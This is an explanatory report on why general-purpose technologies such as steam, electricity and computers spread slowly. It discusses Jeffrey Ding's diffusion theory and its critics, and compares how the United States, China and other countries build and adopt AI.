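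Kang also blames complacency and stalled reform. Japan's inflation-adjusted GDP grew less than 1 percent a year, from $4.7 trillion in 1990 to $6.2 trillion in 2019. He calculates that it would have reached about $11 trillion with 3 percent annual growth. The number of Japanese students in the United States fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023, which Kang takes as a sign that the country had turned inward.

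Ding's reply addresses population but not reform. Lack of reform and slow computerisation may overlap as explanations, since a country that avoids reform will probably also be slow to reorganise its offices around computers. Japan's property and stock market bubble also burst at the start of the 1990s, leaving its banks with bad loans for years, and its working-age population has been shrinking since the middle of that decade. Growth of 3 percent was therefore a very demanding standard. Slow computerisation probably held Japan back, but it is hard to say by how much.

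### Soviet research and Soviet factories

Ding's Soviet example comes from a 2023 paper, separate from the industrial revolutions in his book. The paper is about a "diffusion deficit", which a country has when it is strong at producing new technology but weak at spreading it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik and trained large numbers of scientists, so observers who counted research and inventions rated its prospects highly, but its ordinary factories were much less impressive. Ding's article *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) cites a 1969 Central Intelligence Agency assessment that found no major branch of industry in which the average Soviet technology in use matched that of the United States or Western Europe.

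Ding contrasts this with the opposite case, the United States before 1914. An observer who looked only at scientific discoveries would have underrated the Americans and overrated the Soviets.

The Soviet case shows that research alone does not modernise an economy. It is weaker evidence for Ding's idea that the spread of technology depends on skills, because the Soviet Union had plenty of engineers. Skill infrastructure would not have solved its lack of competition between firms, or the risk that managers would miss their production targets if they stopped a line to install better equipment.

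### Testing the idea across many countries

Ding also ran a statistical test, because three industrial revolutions and one failed superpower are not many cases. He compared software-engineering training with computer use across a much broader group of countries, including ones that were never great powers. According to Gao, the data run from 1995 to 2020 and cover both developed and emerging economies. Countries with stronger software-engineering education tended to computerise further, which supports Ding's theory.

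The test helps because it does not depend on how a historian interprets a particular country's history. But rich countries tend to have both more computers and better universities, and the spread of computers itself encourages students to learn programming. These effects are hard to separate from the effect of training when all of them grow together. The test also covers only the link between skills and the spread of computers. Ding still relies on the historical cases for the claim that this spread decides which great power leads.

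### Does China have a diffusion deficit?

Ding applied the same reasoning to China and summarised the results for a commission of the US Congress (Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*). He used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted indicators into two groups. One measured innovation capacity and included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The other measured diffusion capacity and included the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged the country's world rankings in each group, so a lower number is better.

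| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Gap between the two | 33.4 places | 15.0 places |

The two countries were almost level on innovation, but China was about 20 places behind on diffusion. Ding concluded that people who judge China by its patents, scientific papers and research budgets overestimate its ability to keep growing.

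The method exaggerates the deficit somewhat. A country of 1.4 billion people can easily have three excellent universities and three firms with huge research budgets, but its size doesn't help it on measures of how well the whole economy connects businesses and universities. This probably explains why the United States also has a gap of 15 places. China was also much poorer than the United States in 2020, and poorer countries usually do worse on broad measures of technology use. In addition, a gap of 20 places in average rank could reflect a large difference in performance or a small one. The remaining gap between China and the United States is too wide to dismiss, but it is a rough estimate.

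Ding cites other evidence that China trails the United States in adopting technology. In a 2017 report, China ranked 83rd in the world for access to and use of information and communications technology, 67 places behind the United States. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that American firms' average cloud computing adoption rate was more than 85 percent in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. He acknowledged that China had been quick to deploy mobile payments and high-speed rail, but did not think these were typical.

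To compare skills, Ding counted universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021 there were 159 in the United States and 29 in China. Publishing at a top conference is closer to what matters in leading-sector theory, so the count is an awkward measure of how many ordinary engineers a country trains. His figures on education spending are more relevant. In 2018 China spent a smaller share of its GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, although it spent a far larger share on research. Ding's later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, adds regulatory obstacles to the factors slowing China down.

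In 2023, Ding told the Senate that Chinese large language models were years behind foreign ones, and blamed a shortage of advanced chips, limits on free speech and a lack of good Chinese-language data. The best Chinese models are now only months behind. His mistake was about production, and his main argument is about deployment, but the mistake shows how quickly an apparent bottleneck in AI can stop mattering.

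It is less clear whether China has also been closing the gap in deployment. In October 2025 Ding still described the United States as well placed to win the race to spread AI through the economy. He was more worried that American policymakers would waste this advantage by focusing on keeping inventions away from China. He called shutting out Chinese students self-destructive, because they add to America's supply of AI engineers. He also noted that China's GDP was about 65 percent of America's and that the productivity gap was wider.

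Others, including Rebecca Patterson, are more optimistic about China. Gao considers vocational education one of China's main strengths in spreading technology, and points to a vocational certificate programme that trained more than 4 million technicians in AI-related skills between 2019 and 2023. Such training is close to what Ding means by skill infrastructure, but the number of people trained does not show how many use AI at work. Kang notes that by Ding's own account 78 percent of Chinese growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher total factor productivity, which suggests that China had been good at absorbing new methods. That period ended before the productivity slowdown that World Bank researchers described in 2020.

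Ding's two ranks are for 2020, before generative AI was in wide use, so they cannot show where China stands now. Direct figures on AI use are a better guide than an index built from older technologies.

### Can governments use the theory?

Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but doubts that Ding's alternative helps much with prediction. He argues that people can only be sure a technology is general-purpose after it has spread, and that without a way to recognise one early, the difference between the two theories has little practical value. If green energy turned out to matter more than AI, a country might need quite different institutions to spread it.

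Ding concedes that nobody can forecast these technologies perfectly, but points to researchers who have tried to identify them early. Sergio Petralia, for example, finds all the patents that use the vocabulary of a particular technology and counts how many fields they belong to. A technology that appears in patents for engines, medicines and farm equipment scores higher than one that appears only in patents for dyes. This is a reasonable answer, although patents show where inventors hope to use a technology rather than where businesses have adopted it. The objection is now somewhat weaker for AI, because firms in most sectors already use it in some form.

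Drezner also complains that the book contains no politics. Spreading a technology creates winners and losers, and someone has to choose between them. The benefits may also take decades to appear, after the politicians who paid for them have left office. Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes deliberately block a technology, citing efforts by the Trump administration and Congress to hold back renewable energy.

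Ding agrees that he has not explained why some countries build better skill infrastructure than others. He suggests two possible reasons for further research to examine. Few people may lobby for spreading a technology because its benefits are shared so widely, whereas support for a single industry has a small group of obvious beneficiaries. Decentralised education systems may also respond faster when employers need new skills. On politicians' short horizons, he cites the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, as a long-term investment that Congress managed to pass. He says his job was to find out how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers, and that putting the answer into practice is up to policymakers.

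Wei and Solingen raise a more basic problem with skill infrastructure, which is that Ding does not say in advance what effective institutions look like. A researcher could therefore find a country where a technology spread and then call its schools effective. Ding answers that institutions can take different forms and serve the same function, as evening lectures for mechanics did in the nineteenth century and computer science degrees did in the twentieth. That is plausible, but the reasoning could still be circular. To avoid this, a researcher would have to measure the number and quality of trained people before the technology spreads, as Ding's statistical test tries to do for software.

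Their remaining criticism is that Ding looks mostly at factors inside each country. A country may also depend on foreign platforms, technical standards and supply chains, and the leading power may decide whether to share its technology, as the United States did with China for several decades. Ding's response in the roundtable does not address this directly, but his congressional testimony offers part of an answer. He cites an estimate, based on 135 years of data, that 93 percent of total factor productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. So even advanced economies have normally grown by borrowing knowledge. But the estimate describes periods when foreigners were mostly willing to sell or share what they knew, so it offers little reassurance to a country that loses access.

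Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks who decides whether a technology has spread successfully, and by what measure. Official figures often make the use of a technology look more orderly and successful than it is. Seow adds that a technology has to be maintained to be useful. He illustrates this with a Russian story in which craftsmen skilfully fit tiny horseshoes to a mechanical steel flea from England, but the flea can then no longer dance.

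Ding answers the point about measurement only with Petralia's patent method, which identifies general-purpose technologies but does not measure their uptake. South Korea's two very different rankings show how much Seow's question matters for AI.

### How much four cases can show

The cases are most convincing as evidence against a strong version of leading-sector theory. If dominating new industries or research were enough to make a country the leading economy, Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union should have managed it. Each had disadvantages that might explain its failure, but it would be a coincidence if these had cancelled out a decisive advantage every time.

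Ding's four cases are less convincing as evidence that diffusion decides the outcome. He developed his theory partly from the same history he uses to support it, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of skills from the effects of population, natural resources, economic policy and luck. In two of them, the country that came out ahead was also a leading inventor. Britain pioneered steam power and mechanical spinning, and Americans invented the transistor and the microprocessor. Ding says that inventing a technology and spreading its use often go together, because a country that develops a method has a head start in using it and because some of the knowledge is hard to pass on without direct experience.

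Only the United States before 1914 clearly overtook the leader with technology that had largely begun elsewhere. But Americans also improved the foreign machines they bought, built their own and soon exported machines to Europe. In none of these cases did a country become an economic leader while still relying on others for its most important technology. Many countries would be relying on others in this way if they used American or Chinese AI.

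Ding also studies only great powers. A small country such as Singapore could become much richer by using AI well without affecting the balance of power, so his cases offer little evidence about how likely that is. His claim is about economic growth, and he told the Senate committee that it may be right to give priority to who innovates first when considering military power, prestige and control over supply chains.

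## Why did steam, electricity and computers take decades to raise productivity?

Ding's theory of great powers depends on general-purpose technologies being slow to raise productivity. If they raised it within a few years, the countries that invented them could collect most of the gains before other countries had learned to use them. Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists disagree about how much of that time went into reorganising production, and some think the delays were shorter than they look.

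The delay has three parts. A technology first has to reach a country, and economists call the time between its invention and its arrival the *adoption lag*. It then has to spread from a few early users to most of the firms and people who could benefit. Finally, those users have to get enough extra output from it to show up in national statistics.

Electricity was slow to raise productivity in American factories mainly because it took more than thirty years to spread. Manufacturers probably began driving machines with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power, but it did not supply half of their factories' power until about 1919. Manufacturing productivity then grew very quickly in the 1920s.

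### How long technologies took to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Historical records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how use grew. Use usually climbs steeply and then levels off, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started recently. In their 2008 draft, they estimate that the United States adopted merchant steamships and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. An American inventor patented a steamboat in 1788, so the American lag is 25 years. But Japanese companies were already running steamships in the 1870s, so the estimated dates include some of the time a technology took to spread after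 the first ships appeared.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years, with much shorter lags for newer technologies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years |
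| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

Comin and Hobijn estimate that a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention. This acceleration began long before computers or modern globalisation. Adoption lags also shrank faster for poor countries than for rich ones, which should have helped poor countries catch up.

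### Why incomes still grew apart

Poor countries failed to catch up because they used the technologies much less after getting them. Comin and Mestieri compared how intensively countries used each technology, using measures such as the number of computers or the tonnes of steel made by a particular method, adjusted for the size of each economy. The average country used a technology 47 percent as intensively as a group of 17 Western countries, which included Japan. Use of spindles was about 83 percent of the Western level, while use of cars was about 27 percent. The gap was generally larger for newer technologies.

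Differences in technology adoption had a big effect on incomes. Average income per head in the Western group was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap widened by a factor of almost 4. When Comin and Mestieri put only their estimates of technology use into a growth model, the gap widened by a factor of about 3. In the nineteenth century, half of the widening in the model came from differences in when technologies arrived. In the twentieth, it came from differences in how much countries used them. If the gap in how much countries used technologies had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been about the same as in 1820.

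People also buy more cars and computers because they are rich, which complicates the calculation. Comin and Mestieri allowed for this by assuming that demand for technology rises in proportion to income. When they let demand rise faster than income, technology still accounted for about two thirds of the widening, down from three quarters. They did not try to explain why intensity diverged, so their results show that heavy use matters but not how to achieve it.

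*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a newer study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, suggests that the gap in intensity may be closing. It added mobile networks and green technologies to the data. Developing economies still used the average technology only 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, but they reached 98 percent for third-generation mobile networks and 135 percent for fourth-generation ones. However, the mobile figures include everyone living within range of a network, even people without smartphones, so they are better evidence that companies built networks quickly than that people used them heavily.

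### Electricity and the factory

The electric motor is the best-known example of a technology that took a long time to raise productivity. The Stanford economist Paul David made it famous around 1990 by comparing computers with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he argued that economists puzzled by slow productivity growth in the computer age should look at how earlier general-purpose technologies had spread.

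A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. When the engine or a shaft broke down, work stopped in a whole room or the entire factory. Workers in large plants also had to oil, align and tighten thousands of feet of shafting and belts.

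When manufacturers first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The switch saved money where a factory needed only a little power or could get cheap power from a distant waterfall, but the work inside the factory went on as before. The World Economic Forum's *The latest technology isn't enough* (2019) quotes David's description of managers laying "one technical system upon a preexisting stratum".

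In the 1890s engineers began to recommend *group drive*, in which a factory divided its machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. Managers could now switch off a group they did not need, and a broken shaft stopped fewer machines. Group drive remained popular until the 1920s, partly because a firm could add motors to its existing equipment without rebuilding the factory.

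The largest gains came with *unit drive*, in which every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts, so they could be built lighter and on a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order that materials passed through them, and could change one department without shutting down the rest. Materials moved faster and workers carried them less. The motor was already an old invention, and most of the improvement came from designing factories to take advantage of it.

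Electricity spread slowly. According to David's figures in the newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of factory machinery's power in 1900, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of factory power at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

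Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, a breadth that would be expected from a general-purpose technology.

### Steam and computers

Steam took even longer than electricity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, at around 0.4 percentage points a year. Early engines burned a great deal of coal, and in 1830 British industry still got about as much power from water wheels as from steam. Steam became much more valuable when engineers made efficient high-pressure engines, and when railways and steamships put them to new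 uses.

Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow, who devised the standard method of estimating total factor productivity, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for three decades, yet labour productivity had grown by only about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s, roughly half its earlier pace.

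David's comparison suggested that economists should wait longer for computers to raise productivity. Edison demonstrated his electric lamp in 1879, and Intel released the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, so 1990 was about as early in the computer age as 1900 had been in the age of electricity. American productivity growth did rise, to nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, and David and Wright had already noted signs of faster growth in 1999. But the improvement faded after about a decade, while the surge of the 1920s, in their view, began a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

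### Why users took so long

One reason is that manufacturers already had working factories. Suppose an old steam-powered mill costs $100 a day to run, while a new electric mill costs $70 a day to run plus $45 a day for the building and machinery. The owner of the old mill should keep it, because $100 is less than $115. But someone building a mill from scratch should choose electricity if a new steam mill would cost $140 a day, including $40 for the building and machinery. A better technology can therefore spread slowly even when every owner makes a sensible decision. David and Wright consider this the main reason electrification was slow before the 1920s, when high investment in new plants sped it up.

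New firms may be the ones to make the change. Esposito and Zhang (2026) found in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later supplied 42 percent of payroll jobs by 1998, while older firms had lost 5.7 million jobs. New firms replace old ones in any period, so computers did not necessarily cause this. In the industries most exposed to automation, older firms fell behind early in the period. The evidence that new firms in those industries later made up the difference is weak, because the margins of error are larger than the estimated gains.

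Learning how to organise the work also takes time. Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer studied cotton spinning in France in the first half of the nineteenth century. Spinners had worked at home until machines required them to move into factories, and nobody yet knew how to lay out or manage a mill. The early mills varied enormously in productivity, and many were very inefficient. Over the following decades productivity rose mainly because the worst mills closed and new ones opened with better methods.

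The three economists compared spinning with paper milling and metalworking, where firms had adopted new techniques without reorganising so completely. In those two industries, the worst plants did not disappear in the same way. This makes learning a more convincing explanation than a general improvement in French business, although the comparison covers only three industries.

A further obstacle is that a technology's makers and users depend on each other's inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg analysed this in a 1995 paper on general-purpose technologies. Suppose a motor company could spend $10 million developing a small motor for lathes, and a lathe company could spend $10 million designing a lathe around it. Together the two products would earn $30 million, split evenly between the companies, but neither would earn anything alone. Each company gains $5 million if both invest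 and loses $10 million if only it invests, so it should invest only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will too.

In practice there are many users, which makes the problem harder. When lathe makers buy motors, the motor company has more reason to improve them, which also benefits printers and weavers. The lathe makers don't share in the gains to printers and weavers, so they invest less than would be best for everyone. A motor company that charges high prices also discourages the users whose inventions would enlarge its market. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both sides would tend to innovate too little and too late. A large, reliable customer can help, as the American military did by buying early semiconductors before they were cheap enough for most businesses.

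### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make measured productivity fall before it rises, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. It happens because statisticians count a new machine as investment but leave out most complementary investment, such as the time employees spend learning new procedures.

Suppose a country has 100 workers, each producing one unit of output a year. For two years, 10 of them stop their usual work to redesign procedures and train their colleagues. Each year of this reorganisation raises every worker's output by 0.06 units from the following year on. The last column of the table includes the reorganisation, valued at what those 10 workers would otherwise have produced.

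| Year | Workers reorganising | Output per ordinary worker | Output that statisticians count | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.06 | 95.4 | 106 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.12 | 112 | 112 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in the first year, although everyone is working and the country is building something valuable. In the third year, measured productivity rises by 17 percent, about three times the true improvement.

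The statistics can then stay too favourable. From year 3 onwards the country produces 12 more units a year than at the start, with no recorded increase in labour or capital. Statisticians therefore attribute the whole gain to total factor productivity. Part of it is really a return on 20.6 units of earlier work that nobody recorded. In general:

measured growth in total factor productivity ≈ true growth − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth) + (hidden capital's share of income × its growth)

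Hidden investment is firms' yearly spending on reorganisation, and hidden capital is what that spending has built up. Measured productivity growth is too low while the spending is rising quickly, and too high once it levels off and firms are benefiting from what they built.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this to computer hardware and software, and estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. They inferred the hidden investment from share prices, since investors often value companies that use a lot of computing far above the value of their recorded assets. Share prices can be badly wrong, as they were in the late 1990s, so the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

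The J-curve is also hard to disprove while it is happening, because a fall in measured productivity could mean either that firms are investing heavily in reorganisation or that they are wasting money on a technology that does not help them. Evidence from individual firms can distinguish the two if those that finish reorganising begin to do better than similar firms that never tried.

### Were the delays really so long?

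Some of the delay with electricity was due to the cost of power. Devine cites a cost comparison from an 1891 lecture in which steam was still cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power. Electricity prices fell substantially in real terms only after 1914 to 1917, as utilities built large power stations and connected them over wider areas. A mill owner who kept a steam engine in 1905 may therefore have understood electricity well and kept steam because it was cheaper.

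Electricity was also not the only cause of the productivity surge in the 1920s. More than a million Europeans a year had been moving to the United States before the First World War interrupted the flow, and new laws then ended mass immigration. After 1920 industrial workers' hourly pay was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than it had been a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour, choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. David and Wright treat this as a separate cause that happened to coincide with electrification. Ford's moving assembly line was also spreading during those years. The World Economic Forum article attributes half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to electrification, but that share is hard to measure because several changes happened together and helped one another.

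Records from individual factories are a better test, but they are scarce for the United States as a whole because the original returns from the Census of Manufacturing no longer exist. Will Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses reports on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926. Factories that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not, though they may have been better run to begin with. Most of these years came before the national surge in productivity, which suggests that some factories gained early but were too few to raise productivity across the country.

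If electricity made a factory 30 percent more productive, but only 5 percent of factories had it, manufacturing as a whole would be 1.5 percent more productive. Spread over the seventeen years from 1883 to 1900, that gain is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, far too little to notice.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel made the same point about computers in the 1990s. Computing equipment was only about 2 percent of American firms' capital, so it could not have added much to growth however good it was. By this reasoning, that small share mostly explained Solow's puzzle. Other economists blamed the statistics, which measure output poorly in banks, hospitals and other services that bought many computers.

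Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubted the recovery in productivity growth in the late 1990s. He found that much of it came from the industries that made computers and other durable goods, rather than from the many businesses using them. Later research found larger gains in retailing, wholesaling and finance, so computers did help their users, but they helped less than the comparison with electricity had led people to expect.

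The length of an adoption lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues put the lag at 56 years for solar power, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954, and at 37 years for electric cars, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype. For much of that time, solar panels cost too much for ordinary electricity supply, and batteries were too poor for a practical family car. The lags therefore include the years engineers needed to make these technologies worth adopting. The same is true of steam, since Watt's engine was much less useful than the high-pressure engines of the 1850s.

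These objections weaken the claim that reorganisation always takes decades, but not the evidence that it matters. Cheap power explains why many manufacturers waited until the First World War to electrify, but it doesn't explain why single-storey factories with separate motors worked so much better than old buildings with one large motor.

### Starting early and reorganising slowly

If most of the benefit comes from reorganisation, a country can start early and still fall behind. Suppose one country begins using a technology immediately and reorganises 2 percent of its economy around it each year, while another begins five years later but reorganises 4 percent a year. By year 10, both have reorganised 20 percent of their economies. By year 20, the late starter has reached 60 percent and the early starter 40. If reorganised businesses produce 20 percent more, the late starter's output is then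 12 percent higher than it would have been without the technology, compared with 8 percent for the early starter. By about year 17, the late starter has also made up for the extra output it missed by starting later.

The example assumes that the late starter can buy the technology on the same terms and that the early starter learns nothing useful from its extra five years. Early users do gain some knowledge that, as Ding notes, is hard to pass on, though latecomers can copy much of the rest. The first firms to use a technology may also keep their customers.

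History suggests that countries that start early with a technology usually also use it well. Inventors in the United States and Britain produced most of the major technologies in Comin and Hobijn's data, and both countries adopted them much sooner than others did. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the same countries tend to rank high in use across technologies.

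Countries' relative speed of adoption has still changed over time. Latin American countries adopted technologies invented before 1950 sooner than the average country, and later ones more slowly. Japan moved in the opposite direction. It adopted steamships as late as Latin America did, but it adopted technologies invented in the twentieth century about as quickly as the United States, although most of them came from elsewhere. Between 1870 and 1980, its income per head rose from 42 percent to 126 percent of the average for today's OECD members, though it ended a third below the American level. Japan also invested heavily in schools and factories during those years, so faster adoption probably explains only part of this growth.

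## Which countries lead in making AI today, and which lead in using it?

The United States leads in making AI by almost every measure, China is second, and no other country comes close to either. AI use is spread much more evenly across countries, and the ranking depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

### Models

American organisations released 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones released 30, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. South Korea came third with 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list of notable models by hand, choosing those that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or matter historically. Many of them are not frontier models, since OpenAI alone released 19 and Alibaba 11.

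The Next Web (2026) reported that China's model count doubled from 15 in a year, but Stanford HAI shows fewer new models in every major region in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, so the 15 probably comes from an earlier edition with an incomplete count for 2024.

The United States leads in building the most capable AI models. Every model that set a new high on Epoch AI's capabilities index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the gap could now reach nine months. The causes include export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the output of a stronger one.

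Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, and that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, similarly puts the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

Stanford HAI's gap of 2.7 percent and Epoch AI's gap of several months can describe the same models. Stanford HAI's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The leading models scored about 1,500 points there in early 2026, so a 2.7 percent gap is roughly 40 points, and the stronger model wins about 56 percent of the votes. Voters often ask questions that both models can answer well, while Epoch AI's index includes much harder tasks.

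### Money, chips and people

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion into AI in China, according to The Next Web's report on the Stanford survey. The US total was 23 times China's, up from nearly 12 times the year before. California alone received $218 billion.

Chinese figures suggest a narrower gap. The China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that publishes the country's internet statistics, counted about 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion) of AI financing in the first half of 2026. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！* (郑, 2026) reports that this was already 182 percent of the total for 2025. That implies a 2025 total of about 137 billion yuan ($19 billion), about 50 percent more than the Stanford figure. American investment was still 15 times as large.

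China is also far behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

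The official Chinese figure is close to Epoch AI's. 郑 gives China's AI computing capacity in June 2026 as 2,185 exaflops, up 177 percent in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, or about what a thousand H100 chips supply in the half-precision arithmetic that Chinese statistics normally use. China therefore had the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s, while Epoch AI's numbers imply about 2 million six months earlier. The world total in the Stanford survey is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s and is growing more than threefold a year.

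China will struggle to close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. One of its newest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

Talent is harder to count. The data company Zeki identified about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than four times as many as in India (50,500) or Germany (48,500). But Zeki does not cover China, which employs more of the very best researchers than the United States does, according to the estimate Sebastian Mallaby cited. Switzerland and Singapore each have about 110 leading AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since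 2017, and about half of that fall came in the last year.

Which country leads in AI patents depends on whether researchers measure quantity or influence. China received about 98,000 AI patents in 2024, and the United States received about 16,000. But American patents received 52 percent of all later citations between 2010 and 2024, while Chinese patents received 30 percent. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country.

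### Who uses it

Microsoft's estimates are the widest comparison of AI use. The second-quarter report, published on 21 September 2026, covers 147 economies (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026). Each figure below is the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI.

| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
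| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Ireland | 41.7 | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| France | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| Norway | 45.3 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| Canada | 33.5 | 37.3 | 38.5 |
| United States | 26.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Germany | 26.5 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Japan | 16.7 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| World | 15.1 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

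IT之家 gave 70.1 percent as the UAE's second-quarter figure for generative AI use, but Microsoft's table lists that number for the first quarter. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) and อินโฟเควสท์ both give 73.3 percent.

The AI adoption rate in the United States rose by 1.7 percentage points in the quarter, faster than the world's, so it has not stalled as MediaPost's headline claimed. The country stayed in 21st place because rates also rose in the countries just above it. Microsoft (2026) had ranked it 24th at the end of 2025.

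### How Microsoft estimates a national rate

The method in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with diagnostic data from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share it. Among users who spent at least 90 minutes in a month doing anything on the computer, the researchers calculate the share who visited any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. The 90-minute minimum excludes people who hardly use their computers and would pull the rate down.

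In some countries, particularly in Europe, few people share their data. If a country's sharing rate is below the world average, the researchers mix its result with the global one:

adjusted share = (country's sharing rate ÷ world sharing rate) × country's AI share + the remaining weight × world AI share

They then adjust for people without a computer. They divide the number of active Windows machines by Windows' market share to estimate the total number of computers, and compare that with the working-age population. They convert the result to a score from 0.1, for the country with the fewest computers per person, to about 1, for those with the most. Finally, they estimate phone use from the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, add it to computer use, and subtract people who probably use both.

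The table uses an invented country as its example. People there share data at half the world rate, the country's computer score is 0.55, and its phones and computers generate equal web traffic. The world's AI share is 20 percent.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI users among Windows users who share data | observed | 40% |
| Mix with the world share | half of 40% + half of 20% | 30% |
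| Allow for people without computers | 30% × 0.55 | 16.5% |
| Estimate use on phones | 16.5% × 1 | 16.5% |
| Combine and remove the overlap | 16.5% + 16.5% − 2.7% | 30.3% |

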